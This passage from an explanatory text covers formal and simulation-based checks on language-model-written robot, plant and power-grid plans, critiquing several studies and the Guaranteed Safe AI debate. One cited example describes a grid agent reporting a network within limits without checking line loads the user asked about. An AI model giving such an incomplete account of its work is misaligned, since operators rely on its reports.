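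Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, apply this kind of check to programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote for real robots. They divide a robot's functions into sensing functions, such as `pedestrian_observed()`, which return true or false, and execution functions, such as `stop()`, which make the robot act. Each function corresponds to a proposition, and the rules may use only these propositions.

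Their main example is a wheeled outdoor robot with this rule:

**G**(pedestrian → **X** ¬publish_velocity)

The temporal operator **X** means "at the next step". If a pedestrian is ahead now, the robot must not send a velocity command at the next step. The delay gives the robot one step to react, since a person can appear just as it acts.

Take a simplified program for this robot:

```
if pedestrian_observed():
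    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

The check has five stages.

1. **Program to syntax tree.** An ordinary parser splits the program into its parts. The root has two branches, the `if` and the call to `velocity_publisher()`. The test and the call to `stop()` hang below the `if`.
2. **Tree to automaton.** An automaton is a finite set of states with arrows between them. A built-in rule for each keyword turns its part of the tree into a small automaton, and an algorithm joins these in program order. Here the result has three main states: Check, Stop and Drive. Check leads to Stop if there is a pedestrian and to Drive if there is not. Stop always leads to Drive.
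3. **A transition system for the surroundings.** This has one state for every combination of sensor readings, so here it has two, pedestrian and no pedestrian. Arrows connect every state to every other and to itself, because people may come and go at any time.
4. **Product.** The system pairs each program state with each state of the surroundings, giving 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. One pair leads to another if the program can make its move on the current sensor reading and the surroundings can make theirs.
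5. **Check of every run.** NuSMV, an open-source model checker, searches the product for a run that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns the run as a counterexample. If there is none, every possible run obeys the rule.

The simplified program fails, as this run shows:

| Moment | Program state | Pedestrian ahead | Velocity command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check | Yes | No |
| 2 | Stop | Yes, a second person | No |
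| 3 | Drive | Yes or no | Yes: rule broken |

The program stops for the first person and then drives off without looking again. Changing `if` to `while` fixes this. After each stop the program returns to Check, and it can reach Drive only when the latest check found nobody.

The second stage limits what a language model may write, because the converter can handle only programs that use the fixed set of keywords and structures it has rules for.

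### What happened on the robots

Yang and colleagues asked the model for a program to turn a robot right at a 90-degree intersection, and changed the random seed to get two different programs. The first had the flaw just described, and when they ran it, the robot sent a velocity command with a pedestrian in view. The second program passed the check, and the robot drove safely with it.

In another test, an indoor robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge. A rule allowed it to ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were there. One program checked for the backpack, asked somebody to load it and, if the answer was no, asked the next person. The model checker found that this program could break the rule, because the first person might say no and walk off with the backpack, and the robot would still ask the next person to load it. A tester could easily miss this case. A second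 program passed the check, and the robot carried it out.

These demonstrations cover only a few programs, so they show that the method can catch real mistakes but not how often it does. The propositions also leave out a lot of detail. In the driving test, "publish velocity" is true at any speed, so the checker cannot distinguish slow driving from fast, and a program that stopped the robot by sending a velocity of zero would count as breaking the rule. "Pedestrian" stands for the output of a sensing function, so if the camera misses someone, the program can obey the rule and still hit them.

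The transition system is also very conservative, because it allows any sensed fact to change at any moment. Suppose a kitchen robot senses whether the stove is on, and the rule is that if the stove is on, the robot must not leave at the next step. Plan B would fail this check because, although the robot switches the burner off at step 4, the model allows the burner to come back on while the robot is picking up the pot. To pass, the plan would need to have the robot check the stove again just before leaving.

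VAL assumes the opposite. In PDDL, a fact stays as it is until an action in the plan changes it, so the stove stays off. This assumption suits a kitchen where nobody else touches the controls. When other people are around, the cautious model is more accurate, though it will reject some plans that would have been fine.

### Two to the number of propositions

With *n* sensed propositions, the transition system has 2ⁿ states. Every state has an arrow to every state, including itself, so there are 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ arrows.

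| Sensed propositions | States of the surroundings | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The product multiplies the number of states again by the number of states in the program. Yang and colleagues used few propositions, which kept them near the top of the table. Their rules for the driving robot use three, for a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign, which gives eight states of the surroundings. The other robots needed only two each. With one yes-or-no fact for each of the 96 objects in an average CAPSafe household, the transition system would have about 8 × 10²⁸ states.

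The limit is less severe in practice. NuSMV can represent large sets of states as logical formulas without listing each state. The modeller can also leave out any proposition that affects neither the program nor the rule, such as the colour of the curtains when checking the stove rule. Both methods help most when the facts are mostly independent of one another. A model checker may still be unable to handle a robot whose behaviour depends on dozens of readings at once.

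### Joining safe plans together

A natural approach is to check short plans separately and then join them. Yang and colleagues did this with driving manoeuvres such as going straight, turning left and making a U-turn. They also published a theorem that, they argue, makes checking the combined plan unnecessary.

The theorem uses the idea of a *bad prefix*, a beginning of a run that has already broken the rule. It has two assumptions:

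1. Each plan satisfies the rule on its own.
2. The handover is harmless. Take any history that has not yet broken the rule, then add the state in which the first plan hands over and the state in which the second begins. The result must not be a bad prefix.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the joined plan also satisfies the rule. They then repeat the argument to extend it to any number of plans in any order.

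In a kitchen, the rule "never B after A" could forbid lighting the burner (B) after spraying the stove with a flammable cleaner (A).

| Plan | What happens | "Never B after A" |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, idle | Satisfied, since B never happens |
| Second | idle, B | Satisfied, since A never happens |
| First, then second | A, idle, idle, B | Broken |

Both of the theorem's assumptions hold. Each plan is safe on its own, and the handover adds only two idle states, which cannot turn a good history into a bad one. But the joined plan lights the burner after spraying the stove, which breaks the rule, so the theorem as stated in 2024 is false for this rule.

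The error is in the last part of the proof. Yang and colleagues split the combined run into the first plan's part, the handover and the second plan's part, and argue that none of them contains a bad prefix. They say the second plan's part has none because the second plan satisfies the rule. The second plan does satisfy it when starting with a clean history, but here it starts after A. The violation needs one event from each plan, so checking the parts separately cannot reveal it.

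The idle step at the start of the second plan is also realistic, because the algorithm that converts programs into automata gives every automaton a first state with no action in it. Even a plan that does B immediately therefore begins with a blank state, which doesn't violate the handover condition.

The reasoning works for simpler rules. The stove rule concerns one state at a time, and the pedestrian rule concerns two neighbouring states. Any two neighbouring states in the joined run lie inside the first plan, inside the second, or across the handover, so checking those three places is enough, as long as the handover check covers the histories that the first plan can produce. The robot obeyed its rule while driving a combined route, but all seven rules in the experiments cover at most one step ahead, so none of them could have exposed the problem.

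Yang and colleagues posted a revised version in November 2025 and still state in its abstract that "any arbitrary combination" of verified programs will satisfy the safety specifications. This claim is too broad for rules that depend on history. The two kitchen plans are a counterexample regardless of how the proof works, so a correct theorem needs assumptions that exclude either such rules or such pairs of plans.

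The checker can fix this by tracking what has already happened. For the rule "never B after A", it needs a small automaton with two states, "A has not happened" and "A has happened", and it tests each plan from both. The second kitchen plan passes if A has not happened and fails if it has, so a library of plans could list it as safe only before the stove has been sprayed. Testing from both states doubles the work for this rule. In general, the work grows with the number of past events the checker has to track for the rule.

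Checking the joined plan directly may take less computation than the theorem's purpose suggests. When one plan follows another, the sizes of their automata add instead of multiplying, so the combined check is roughly as large as the two separate checks together. The theorem saves more work when a robot has a library of manoeuvres, because ten manoeuvres can form 100,000 different sequences of five, and each sequence would otherwise need its own check.

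Fixed plans have a similar problem with starting states. Suppose one plan heats the soup and ends with the robot in the kitchen and the stove on, which is allowed. A second plan sends the robot to lay the dining table, and VAL has passed it for a starting state with the stove off. Running the second plan after the first makes the robot leave the kitchen with the stove on, which breaks the stove rule. This problem is easy to fix, because VAL can check the two plans as one list from the beginning.

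Engineers of safety-critical systems knew of this difficulty long before language models. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011) attributes failures in systems built from components mainly to unintended or incorrect interactions between them. He recommends keeping components apart where possible and identifying explicitly what each one assumes about its surroundings, with help from a model checker. In the table-laying plan, the missing assumption is that the stove is off at the start.

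### Training on the programs that passed

Yang and colleagues also used the checker to produce training data. They asked the model for several programs per task, checked each one, and kept those that satisfied every rule. They then fine-tuned the model on these programs, each paired with its task, with no human labelling. The training set had 100 pairs, all for driving tasks such as going straight for 10 metres.

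On a separate set of driving tasks, fine-tuning raised the model's probability of writing a program that obeyed the rules to nearly 100 percent, an increase of more than 50 percent. One worked example in the prompt had the same effect without any training, so fine-tuning was mainly useful when nobody could supply an example.

The 30 percent improvement in the paper's abstract was measured on different robots. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on the backpack task and on a robot dog that had to find a target and send a signal, with 20 programs per task. Compliance rose by 30 percent on average, but the paper does not make clear whether this means percentage points. It is also inconsistent about whether the backpack rule was part of the training, and two tasks are weak evidence for its conclusion that the method helps with any robot. The revised version reports the same 30 percent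 and adds that training on short component programs takes half as long as training on complete ones, a saving that relies on the composition theorem.

The fine-tuned model's programs obey the rules more often, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often the programs complete their tasks. Their result therefore does not show how often the programs complete tasks safely. A program that does nothing would satisfy all three driving rules and qualify as a training example, because it never sends a velocity command and never stops.

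One of the three driving rules also looks wrong. In the 2024 version it reads

**G**(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop_sign) → **X** ¬stop)

where ∨ means "or". The part before the arrow is true when there is no pedestrian, no car, and there *is* a stop sign. In that situation the robot must not stop. The second ¬ is probably a misprint, and the intended rule was presumably that the robot should not stop for no reason. But if the checker used the formula as printed, the training rewarded the model for driving past stop signs, and the results counted that as better compliance.

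### The conditions attached to a pass

A pass is a conditional statement, and the two kinds of check have different conditions.

| | VAL on a fixed plan | Model checking, as in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | One | Every run of the program |
| Starting state | The one in the task file | Every combination of sensor readings |
| Changes in the world | Only those listed as effects of the plan's actions | Any sensed fact, at any step |
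| Rules covered | Those in the files | Those given to the checker |
| Goal | Checked | Not checked |
| Examples of what can still go wrong | The robot drops the pot; the stove was on all along | The camera misses a person; the robot drives too fast |

VAL's verdict holds only if the starting facts are true and each action does what the domain file lists. The second assumption fails if a burner sticks. The model checker's verdict depends less on how the surroundings begin or change, but it still depends on the sensors, the propositions and a correct translation from program to automaton.

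*MAGS* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents turn a program into a form that a verifier can check, attach a safety certificate, and convert it back into a runnable program. In one set of tests, all 20 verified policies also passed independent checks for collisions and for leaving the permitted area. In the tests on terminal commands, however, a program could pass formal verification and still fail an outside safety test, because the formal description left out behaviour relevant to security. The paper concludes that "verifier soundness alone is insufficient" and that the guarantee is only as strong as the description behind it.

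The certificate in *MAGS* does not cover task success, because defining success for arbitrary tasks would be a separate specification problem. The researchers instead ran the original and verified programs on the same tests and compared the results. This is useful evidence that the safety step did not break anything, but it does not prove that the two programs always behave alike.

A formal model can be useful without predicting everything. Engineers can prove that a robot will always be able to stop in time to avoid a collision without forecasting where each pedestrian will walk. Their model can let other moving objects take any path, up to a maximum speed. The proof covers only collisions in which the robot is at fault, because a cyclist could still ride into a robot that is standing still.

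### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want the safety of advanced AI in general to rest on certificates of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a family of designs that each have three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification under the world model.

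They argue that tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but passing them does not show how it will behave in untested situations, which becomes more worrying as systems become more capable. A proof covers every situation in the model. It also removes the need to trust whoever wrote it, since a small, well-understood program can check a proof found by a very complicated AI.

The guarantee can be probabilistic. For an AI that manages a power grid, a certificate might put an upper limit on the probability of a blackout over the next day. The world model can include probabilities, and where these are unknown, it can allow for a range of possibilities.

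Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepts that formal verification works for software, but points out that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only if the model is accurate and somebody has measured the starting conditions well enough. He argues that neither is realistic for the most concerning threats. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, one would need a model of the human body far more detailed than biology can offer, and a better theorem prover would not provide one.

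Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the approach needs a world model that is good enough for a particular use, not a complete one, and that the model can use cautious assumptions where knowledge is lacking, as the collision proof does with its maximum speed. The 2024 proposal also allows for models that turn out to be wrong. The system can keep comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings and hand control to a simpler backup if they disagree.

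This is a good answer for power grids and chemical plants, where engineers already rely on models and measure most of the quantities that matter. It is less convincing for a household robot, and weaker still for an AI that advises millions of people. Monitoring can detect wrong predictions only about things the model includes, so it would not help with the toddler missing from the kitchen model. A more cautious model also rules out more plans, and if it treats almost any outcome as possible, almost no plan can pass.

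The two sides disagree mainly about how far the method can extend beyond narrow uses. Dickson's examples come from biology and other areas where accurate models cannot be built. The defenders can accept this and still argue that certified systems would be worth having in well-understood industries. But the proposal's larger aim is to protect people from a general-purpose AI operating outside those industries, and the defenders have not shown that certified systems would do that.

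The largest public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA launched it in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The plan had three strands: mathematical tools for writing and checking world models, machine learning that would use those tools, and trials in areas such as energy. ARIA later decided not to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning strand, as it had planned. In 2026 the programme focuses on the tools, which people and general-purpose AI models would use to write specifications and world models and to check proofs about them.

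## Running a plan in a simulator before acting

In the formal model of the kitchen, waiting turns cold soup into hot soup in a single step. A real pot warms gradually, at a rate that depends on the burner, the room and the amount of soup. A simulator computes changes like this from equations, so it can check whether a plan follows rules about temperatures, pressures and voltages. However, each run covers only one set of circumstances.

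### From proposed actions to a list of violations

The system copies the machine's current state into the simulator and applies the proposed actions to the copy. The simulator computes the *trajectory*, the series of states that would follow. A checking program compares each state with the safety limits and reports every violation, usually with its time and size. If it finds none, the system can send the actions to the real machine.

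Suppose the soup must never go above 90 °C, because it might boil over, and a plan heats it for six minutes. The burner delivers *P* = 1,000 watts. The pot loses *h* = 5 watts for every degree it is above the room's 20 °C, and a litre of soup needs *C* = 4,200 joules to warm by one degree. A simple simulator moves forward in steps of Δ*t* = 60 seconds:

*T*ₖ₊₁ = *T*ₖ + (Δ*t* / *C*) × [*P* − *h* × (*T*ₖ − 20)]

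The expression in square brackets is the heat that stays in the pot each second. Multiplying it by Δ*t* gives the heat gained during the step, and dividing that by *C* gives the temperature rise in degrees.

| Minute | One litre (°C) | Half a litre (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 34 | 49 |
| 2 | 48 | 73 |
| 3 | 60 | 94: rule broken |
| 4 | 71 | |
| 5 | 82 | |
| 6 | 92: rule broken | |

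With a litre of soup, the checker rejects the plan at minute 6. If the language model shortens the heating to five minutes, the soup peaks at 82 °C and the plan passes. But with half a litre, the shorter plan would still break the rule at minute 3, and the run with a full litre does not show this.

A formal proof can sometimes cover every case. The heating equation has the exact solution *T*(*t*) = 20 + 200 × (1 − e^(−5*t*/*C*)), which an engineer can use to prove that heating 0.83 litres or more of soup for five minutes is safe. A chemical plant with dozens of interacting flows rarely has such a formula, so engineers simulate it instead, which covers only the cases they run.

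Language models are poor substitutes for the simulator. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) compared a model's temperature forecast for a small electric heater with the solution of the heater's equation. After 30 seconds, the forecast was 3.3 degrees too high. The predicted temperature rose about seven times too fast, roughly as it would if no heat escaped into the room. The researchers found that the model had ignored this heat loss in its written working.

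Newer models have the same weakness on larger problems. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the data for a power network with 118 buses and asked for the flow on every line. Buses are the junctions where lines, generators and consumers connect. The power entering a bus should equal the power leaving it, but in the model's answers the two differed by 83 megawatts on average. When the model called a conventional solver instead, the difference was below a millionth of a megawatt.

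### Recovering from faults in a process plant

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to check how a language model responds to faults in a process plant, such as a blocked pipe or a failing pump. Their system splits an operator's work among six components, only two of which always rely on a language model.

| Component | Job | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects and names the fault | Statistics and machine learning |
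| Planning | Chooses a route from the faulty state back to an acceptable one | Language model |
| Action | Turns the route into commands for valves, pumps and controllers | Language model |
| Simulation | Runs the commands on a model of the plant that includes the fault | Physical equations |
| Validation | Approves the commands or lists what is wrong with them | Fixed rules |
| Reprompting | Adds the objections to the next prompt | Text templates, or a language model if nobody can predict the likely mistakes |

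The two language models also receive facts from the plant's engineering documents, which are stored as a graph. The graph links each piece of equipment to its functions, permitted states and limits. Fixed database queries fetch the part that concerns the current fault.

The validation component applies four groups of tests to the simulated trajectory:

- The plant stays within its operating limits and respects its interlocks, which are automatic blocks on dangerous combinations of settings.
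- It recovers within a set time.
- The controlled quantities do not overshoot their targets too far, and they settle quickly and close to the target.
- The commands do not move valves and pumps faster, further or more often than the hardware permits.

If no proposal passes in time, a separate safety system takes over.

The first test case was a mixing module, which fills three tanks and empties them in sequence into a fourth. It has a main pump, a bypass pump and valves that are either open or closed. The researchers tested five faults, which were a clogged pipe, a leak, a weakened pump, a failed pump and a faulty sensor. They ran each fault ten times with GPT-4.1-mini and ten times with GPT-4o-mini, two small, cheap OpenAI models that were already old in 2026.

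GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs without any revisions, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51. Ten of the 60 runs apparently had no fault, so GPT-4.1-mini would have succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault and GPT-4o-mini in 41.

All of GPT-4o-mini's failures involved the weakened pump or the faulty sensor. With the weakened pump, it succeeded in five of ten runs, and feedback corrected only 44% of the runs that needed it. The model switched on everything the chosen route required, but often switched on the main pump as well. In total, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. With the faulty sensor, it succeeded in six runs, and feedback corrected 33% of those that needed it. Here the mistake came earlier, when the planning model chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked.

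Neither model left out a required activation. Vyas and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the action model to the equipment that the chosen route needs. Comparing two lists could enforce this limit without simulation.

### The reactor

The second case was a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which chemicals continuously flow in, react and flow out. A cooling jacket removes the reaction's heat. Three conventional PID controllers regulate the inflow, liquid level and temperature, each adjusting a valve or pump according to the gap between a measurement and its target. The language model leaves these controllers in place and proposes new targets for them.

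| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling, which slows heat removal | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

A run counted as a success only if the system applied an approved proposal within five revisions. A run that triggered the safety fallback counted as a failure, even if the plant kept running. The table therefore shows how often the language model solved the problem, and the failures were not necessarily dangerous.

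The response to fouling is an example of a good correction. As fouling reduced the reactor's ability to shed heat, the temperature controller opened the cooling valve to its limit, but the temperature still rose past the normal safety threshold. The model then proposed reducing the inflow to slow the reaction and produce less heat. Simulation showed that this would work but would lower production.

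The run counts are more reliable than some of the paper's other figures. The paper reports a 43% recovery rate for GPT-4.1-mini on fouling, but with only two failures, that rate would require 3.5 revised runs, which is impossible. The discussion section also reports 100% success for the model in all scenarios, but the results table shows 28 out of 30.

### When the verifier has nothing to reject

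GPT-4.1-mini's perfect score on the mixing module is evidence about the proposer, because the verifier approved every plan and the results would have been the same without it. The runs show that the verifier didn't reject good plans, but not whether it would have stopped a bad one.

The stuck cooling valve is better evidence for the loop. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two revisions and reached an acceptable answer in all ten runs, so the simulator was catching inadequate proposals and the feedback was helping. With the same fault and verifier, GPT-4o-mini recovered in none of the runs that needed a revision. The verifier blocked its bad proposals before they reached the reactor, but the feedback did not lead the model to an acceptable one.

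The study doesn't measure false acceptances, in which the simulator approves an action that then fails in the plant. These were unlikely because the plant in the experiments was also a simulation, and the paper describes no deliberate mismatch between the two. Vyas and colleagues call their simulator a *digital twin*, although the term strictly means a simulation that exchanges data automatically with a physical machine in both directions.

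The monitoring component also identified the fault for the other components. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator can test actions only against faults that have already been modelled. If the monitoring component misidentified a leak as a clogged pipe, the simulator would test the correction against a clogged pipe instead of the leak.

An earlier version of the system, described in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025), had a more basic problem. Once the permitted revisions ran out, the published algorithm sent the latest action to the plant even though the validator had rejected it, which made the validator only advisory. The 2026 design corrects this by handing over to the safety system. The 2025 paper tested a clogged pipe, for which the right response was to increase the pump's power. GPT-4o took all 15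 correct actions, with one revision, when it had a plain-text description of the plant. When it had simulation code instead, it took 12 of the 15 and needed six revisions.

### Repairing a power grid in a sandbox

Power grids suit this method because engineers already have reliable solvers for them. A power-flow solver takes the generation and demand at each bus and finds the voltages at which all the flows balance. For active power, the kind that does useful work, the equation at bus *i* is

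*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ × Σⱼ *V*ⱼ [*G*ᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + *B*ᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

*P*ᵢ is the power generated at that bus minus the power consumed there. *V* is the size of the voltage and θ its phase angle. *G* and *B* describe how easily the lines carry current. A similar equation covers reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. The solver adjusts the voltages and angles until every equation holds.

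In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks that each bus stays within its voltage range, each line stays within its rated load, and no bus loses its connection to the grid. A language model proposes a sequence of actions, such as opening a switch, adding a battery or cutting demand. The system applies these to a sandboxed copy of the network and runs the solver. If the plan hasn't improved the network's condition, the system restores the earlier copy and prompts the model for another plan.

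The researchers tested six models on networks with up to 69 buses and 29 simultaneous violations. Four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolved every scenario. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-nano, resolved 63% and 44%. The paper's introduction claims better results than baseline approaches, but the experiments compare only language models within the same system. The paper leaves for future work a comparison with conventional optimizers, which grid operators could use for the same job.

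Grid-Agent's algorithm recomputes the violations after each action, but uses the result only to stop early once none remain. The final decision depends on the state at the end, so a plan that overloads a line at one step and relieves it at the next could pass. Plan C in the kitchen would likewise pass a check of its final state.

Rojas and colleagues obtained much lower success rates with GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o and a similar cycle of acting, solving and checking. They tested it on 39 scenarios in networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses, with failures such as a disconnected line or a sudden change in demand. Voltages had to be within 5% of their nominal values, and line loads could not exceed 100%.

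| Network | Scenarios fully repaired | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 | 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 | 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 | 162 |
| All | 17 of 39 | 497 | 237 |

GPT-4o without the solver repaired 3 of the 39 and left 475 violations. But it had only one attempt at each scenario, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the solver and how much from retrying. The agent succeeded less often on larger networks, partly because it ran out of its 50 permitted iterations.

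Rojas and colleagues counted a repair only if a fresh run of the solver found no violations, whatever the language model wrote in its summary. The 22 unrepaired scenarios are still a good result for the verifier, because an operator would know which networks still had problems.

A solver catches violations only of the limits that the system has it test. In an example from Rojas and colleagues, a user disconnects a line and asks about voltage violations or overloads. The agent finds two buses with excessive voltage, lowers the generators' voltage settings and reports that the network is within limits. The printed steps include a voltage check after each change but no check of line loads, which the user had also asked about.

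Power-flow solvers also compute only the steady state, after the network has settled. They do not show the brief surge when a switch closes, or whether that surge would trip a protective relay. For those effects, engineers use a different kind of simulator that runs in very small time steps.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove routes that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, had planned. Radio signals can take around 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Human planners normally study images of the ground and send a list of waypoints for the rover to follow.

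For these drives, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude orbital images and terrain slope data. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then wrote the waypoints in the rover's command language. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then critiqued and revised it.

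The engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the quantities a rover measures and sends home, to check that the commands were compatible with its flight software. Anthropic describes the purpose more broadly, as checking the rover's projected positions and predicting hazards along its route. The 500,000 figure is the number of variables within the simulation, not the number of drives simulated, which neither organisation reports.

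People also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. One was at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the rover's drivers split that part of the route into smaller segments. JPL describes the routes as planned without input from human route planners, but that is true only of the first draft, which people edited before the commands were sent to Mars.

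Neither account mentions whether the simulation had flagged the corridor. A digital twin can test a route only on the terrain in its map, which may omit ripples that are unclear from orbit or show them as too smooth. Even an accurate map of the surface doesn't show how firmly the sand will hold a wheel. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand and never got out.

Perseverance covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second. Its on-board navigation also detects obstacles and steers around them between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how the rover picked one path over others during the second drive. Claude's route, the simulation, the human edits and the rover's own steering therefore all contributed to the safe arrival, and two drives are too few to separate their effects.

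### Errors in the simulator

The soup simulation above is slightly wrong because it assumes that the pot gains heat at a constant rate during each one-minute step, when the rate actually falls continuously as the soup warms. With one-second steps, the six-minute plan peaks at 89.7 °C instead of 91.8 °C, so it obeys the rule and the checker was wrong to reject it. In other systems, large steps can cause the simulation to miss a violation, which is more dangerous.

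Smaller time steps reduce errors in the arithmetic but not in the equations. If the burner delivers 1,200 watts instead of the 1,000 the simulator assumes, or somebody puts a lid on the pot, the simulator will calculate the wrong temperature however small the steps are.

Vyas and Mercangöz made a rare comparison between a simulator and the real machine. They tested a controller on laboratory hardware and on a digital twin written in Python. The controller had to hold two small heaters at a target average temperature while a fan cooled one of them.

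| Controller | Average error on the hardware | Average error on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID | 0.76 degrees | 0.21 degrees |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 degrees | 0.62 degrees |

Both controllers performed better in simulation than on the hardware. Even the PID controller, which uses no language model, had an error more than three times as large on the hardware. Changing room conditions and starting temperatures, which the researchers give as reasons for building the twin, may explain some of the difference. The researchers did not set out to measure the twin's accuracy, so these figures are only a rough indication of it.

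The twin also differed from the hardware in that it paused while GPT-3.5 was working. On the hardware, the model and its checks took 34 seconds on average and 73 seconds at worst, and the heaters stayed on during that time. The temperatures the model had used were therefore out of date when its answer arrived, which led to more revisions and further delay. A verifier for a moving machine should start its simulation from the machine's predicted state at the time the verdict will be ready.

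Engineers can allow for simulator error by tightening the limits. Suppose they know that the real temperature never differs from the simulated one by more than ε degrees. If the checker passes only plans with

*T*_simulated ≤ 90 − ε

at every moment, the real temperature stays at or below 90 °C. With ε = 5, the five-minute plan still passes, because its simulated peak is 82 °C. With ε = 10, the checker refuses it. A poor simulator therefore either lets unsafe plans through or, with an honest margin, blocks many good ones.

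The error ε is hard to know because it can be measured only under the conditions present at the time, and a fault is a departure from those conditions. The error also tends to grow over the planning horizon, so a margin that is adequate after ten seconds may be too small after ten minutes. Vyas and colleagues list such margins and continual recalibration of the twin among the requirements for using their system in a real plant.

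### Disturbances nobody simulated

Even a perfectly accurate simulation can leave out an event that affects whether a plan is safe. The reactor study, for example, tested its three faults one at a time. If a correction for fouling relies on the outlet pump, and the pump weakens an hour later, the earlier approval gives little assurance that the correction is still safe.

Testing faults in combination quickly increases the number of simulator runs needed. A plant with 20 possible faults has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each can occur at different times and with different severity. Engineers normally choose the combinations that seem most likely or most harmful, so what the check covers depends on their judgement.

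A model checker can check every combination of a few yes-or-no events. But continuous temperatures and flows have infinitely many possible states, and tools that compute safe bounds on all of them work only on fairly small or simple systems.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

Sixty successes in a row sound impressive, but they are compatible with a substantial failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the runs leave plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level:

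*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works well once *n* is above about 30.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 (the Mars drives) | 78% |
| 10 (GPT-4.1-mini with the stuck cooling valve) | 26% |
| 60 (GPT-4.1-mini on the mixing module) | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Sixty runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in 20 faults. Ten runs per fault are also too few to detect small differences. For example, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in nine runs with fouling and GPT-4.1-mini in eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

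GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 33 seconds per run on the mixing module. At that speed, 3,000 runs would take a little over a day on one computer, which is practical. Three million would take about three years, although many computers could share the work.

The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble the situations the system will meet in use. Vyas and colleagues do not describe varying the severity or timing of a fault between its ten runs. If these stayed the same, the repetitions mainly measured variation in the language model's answers, and the table's limits apply only to those exact faults. Gill and colleagues removed most of that variation by setting the model to give the same answer to the same prompt. This makes an experiment easier to reproduce, but repeating an identical run adds no information.

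Checking a single plan takes less computation, because the language model writes it only once. A simulator could run the five-minute soup plan thousands of times with different amounts of soup, burner powers and room temperatures. If one pot in a hundred holds too little soup, about 300 random runs give a 95% chance of including at least one such pot.

For rarer problems, engineers often search for failures instead of sampling at random. An optimizer changes the conditions to push the simulated temperature closer to its limit, and would soon find that reducing the amount of soup does this. This can find a dangerous case in far fewer runs. But because the search favours bad conditions, its results do not directly give a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

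## Scoring safety over the planning horizon

A four-second driving plan, simulated in steps of a tenth of a second, gives 40 states, and a verifier may test each one against several rules. The verifier must then combine these checks into one result for the loop to use. A pass or fail result is enough to decide whether to release a plan, but picking the best of 15 plans requires a numerical score. The method used to compute that score determines which dangers affect it clearly and which are hidden by averaging.

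### From many checks to one number

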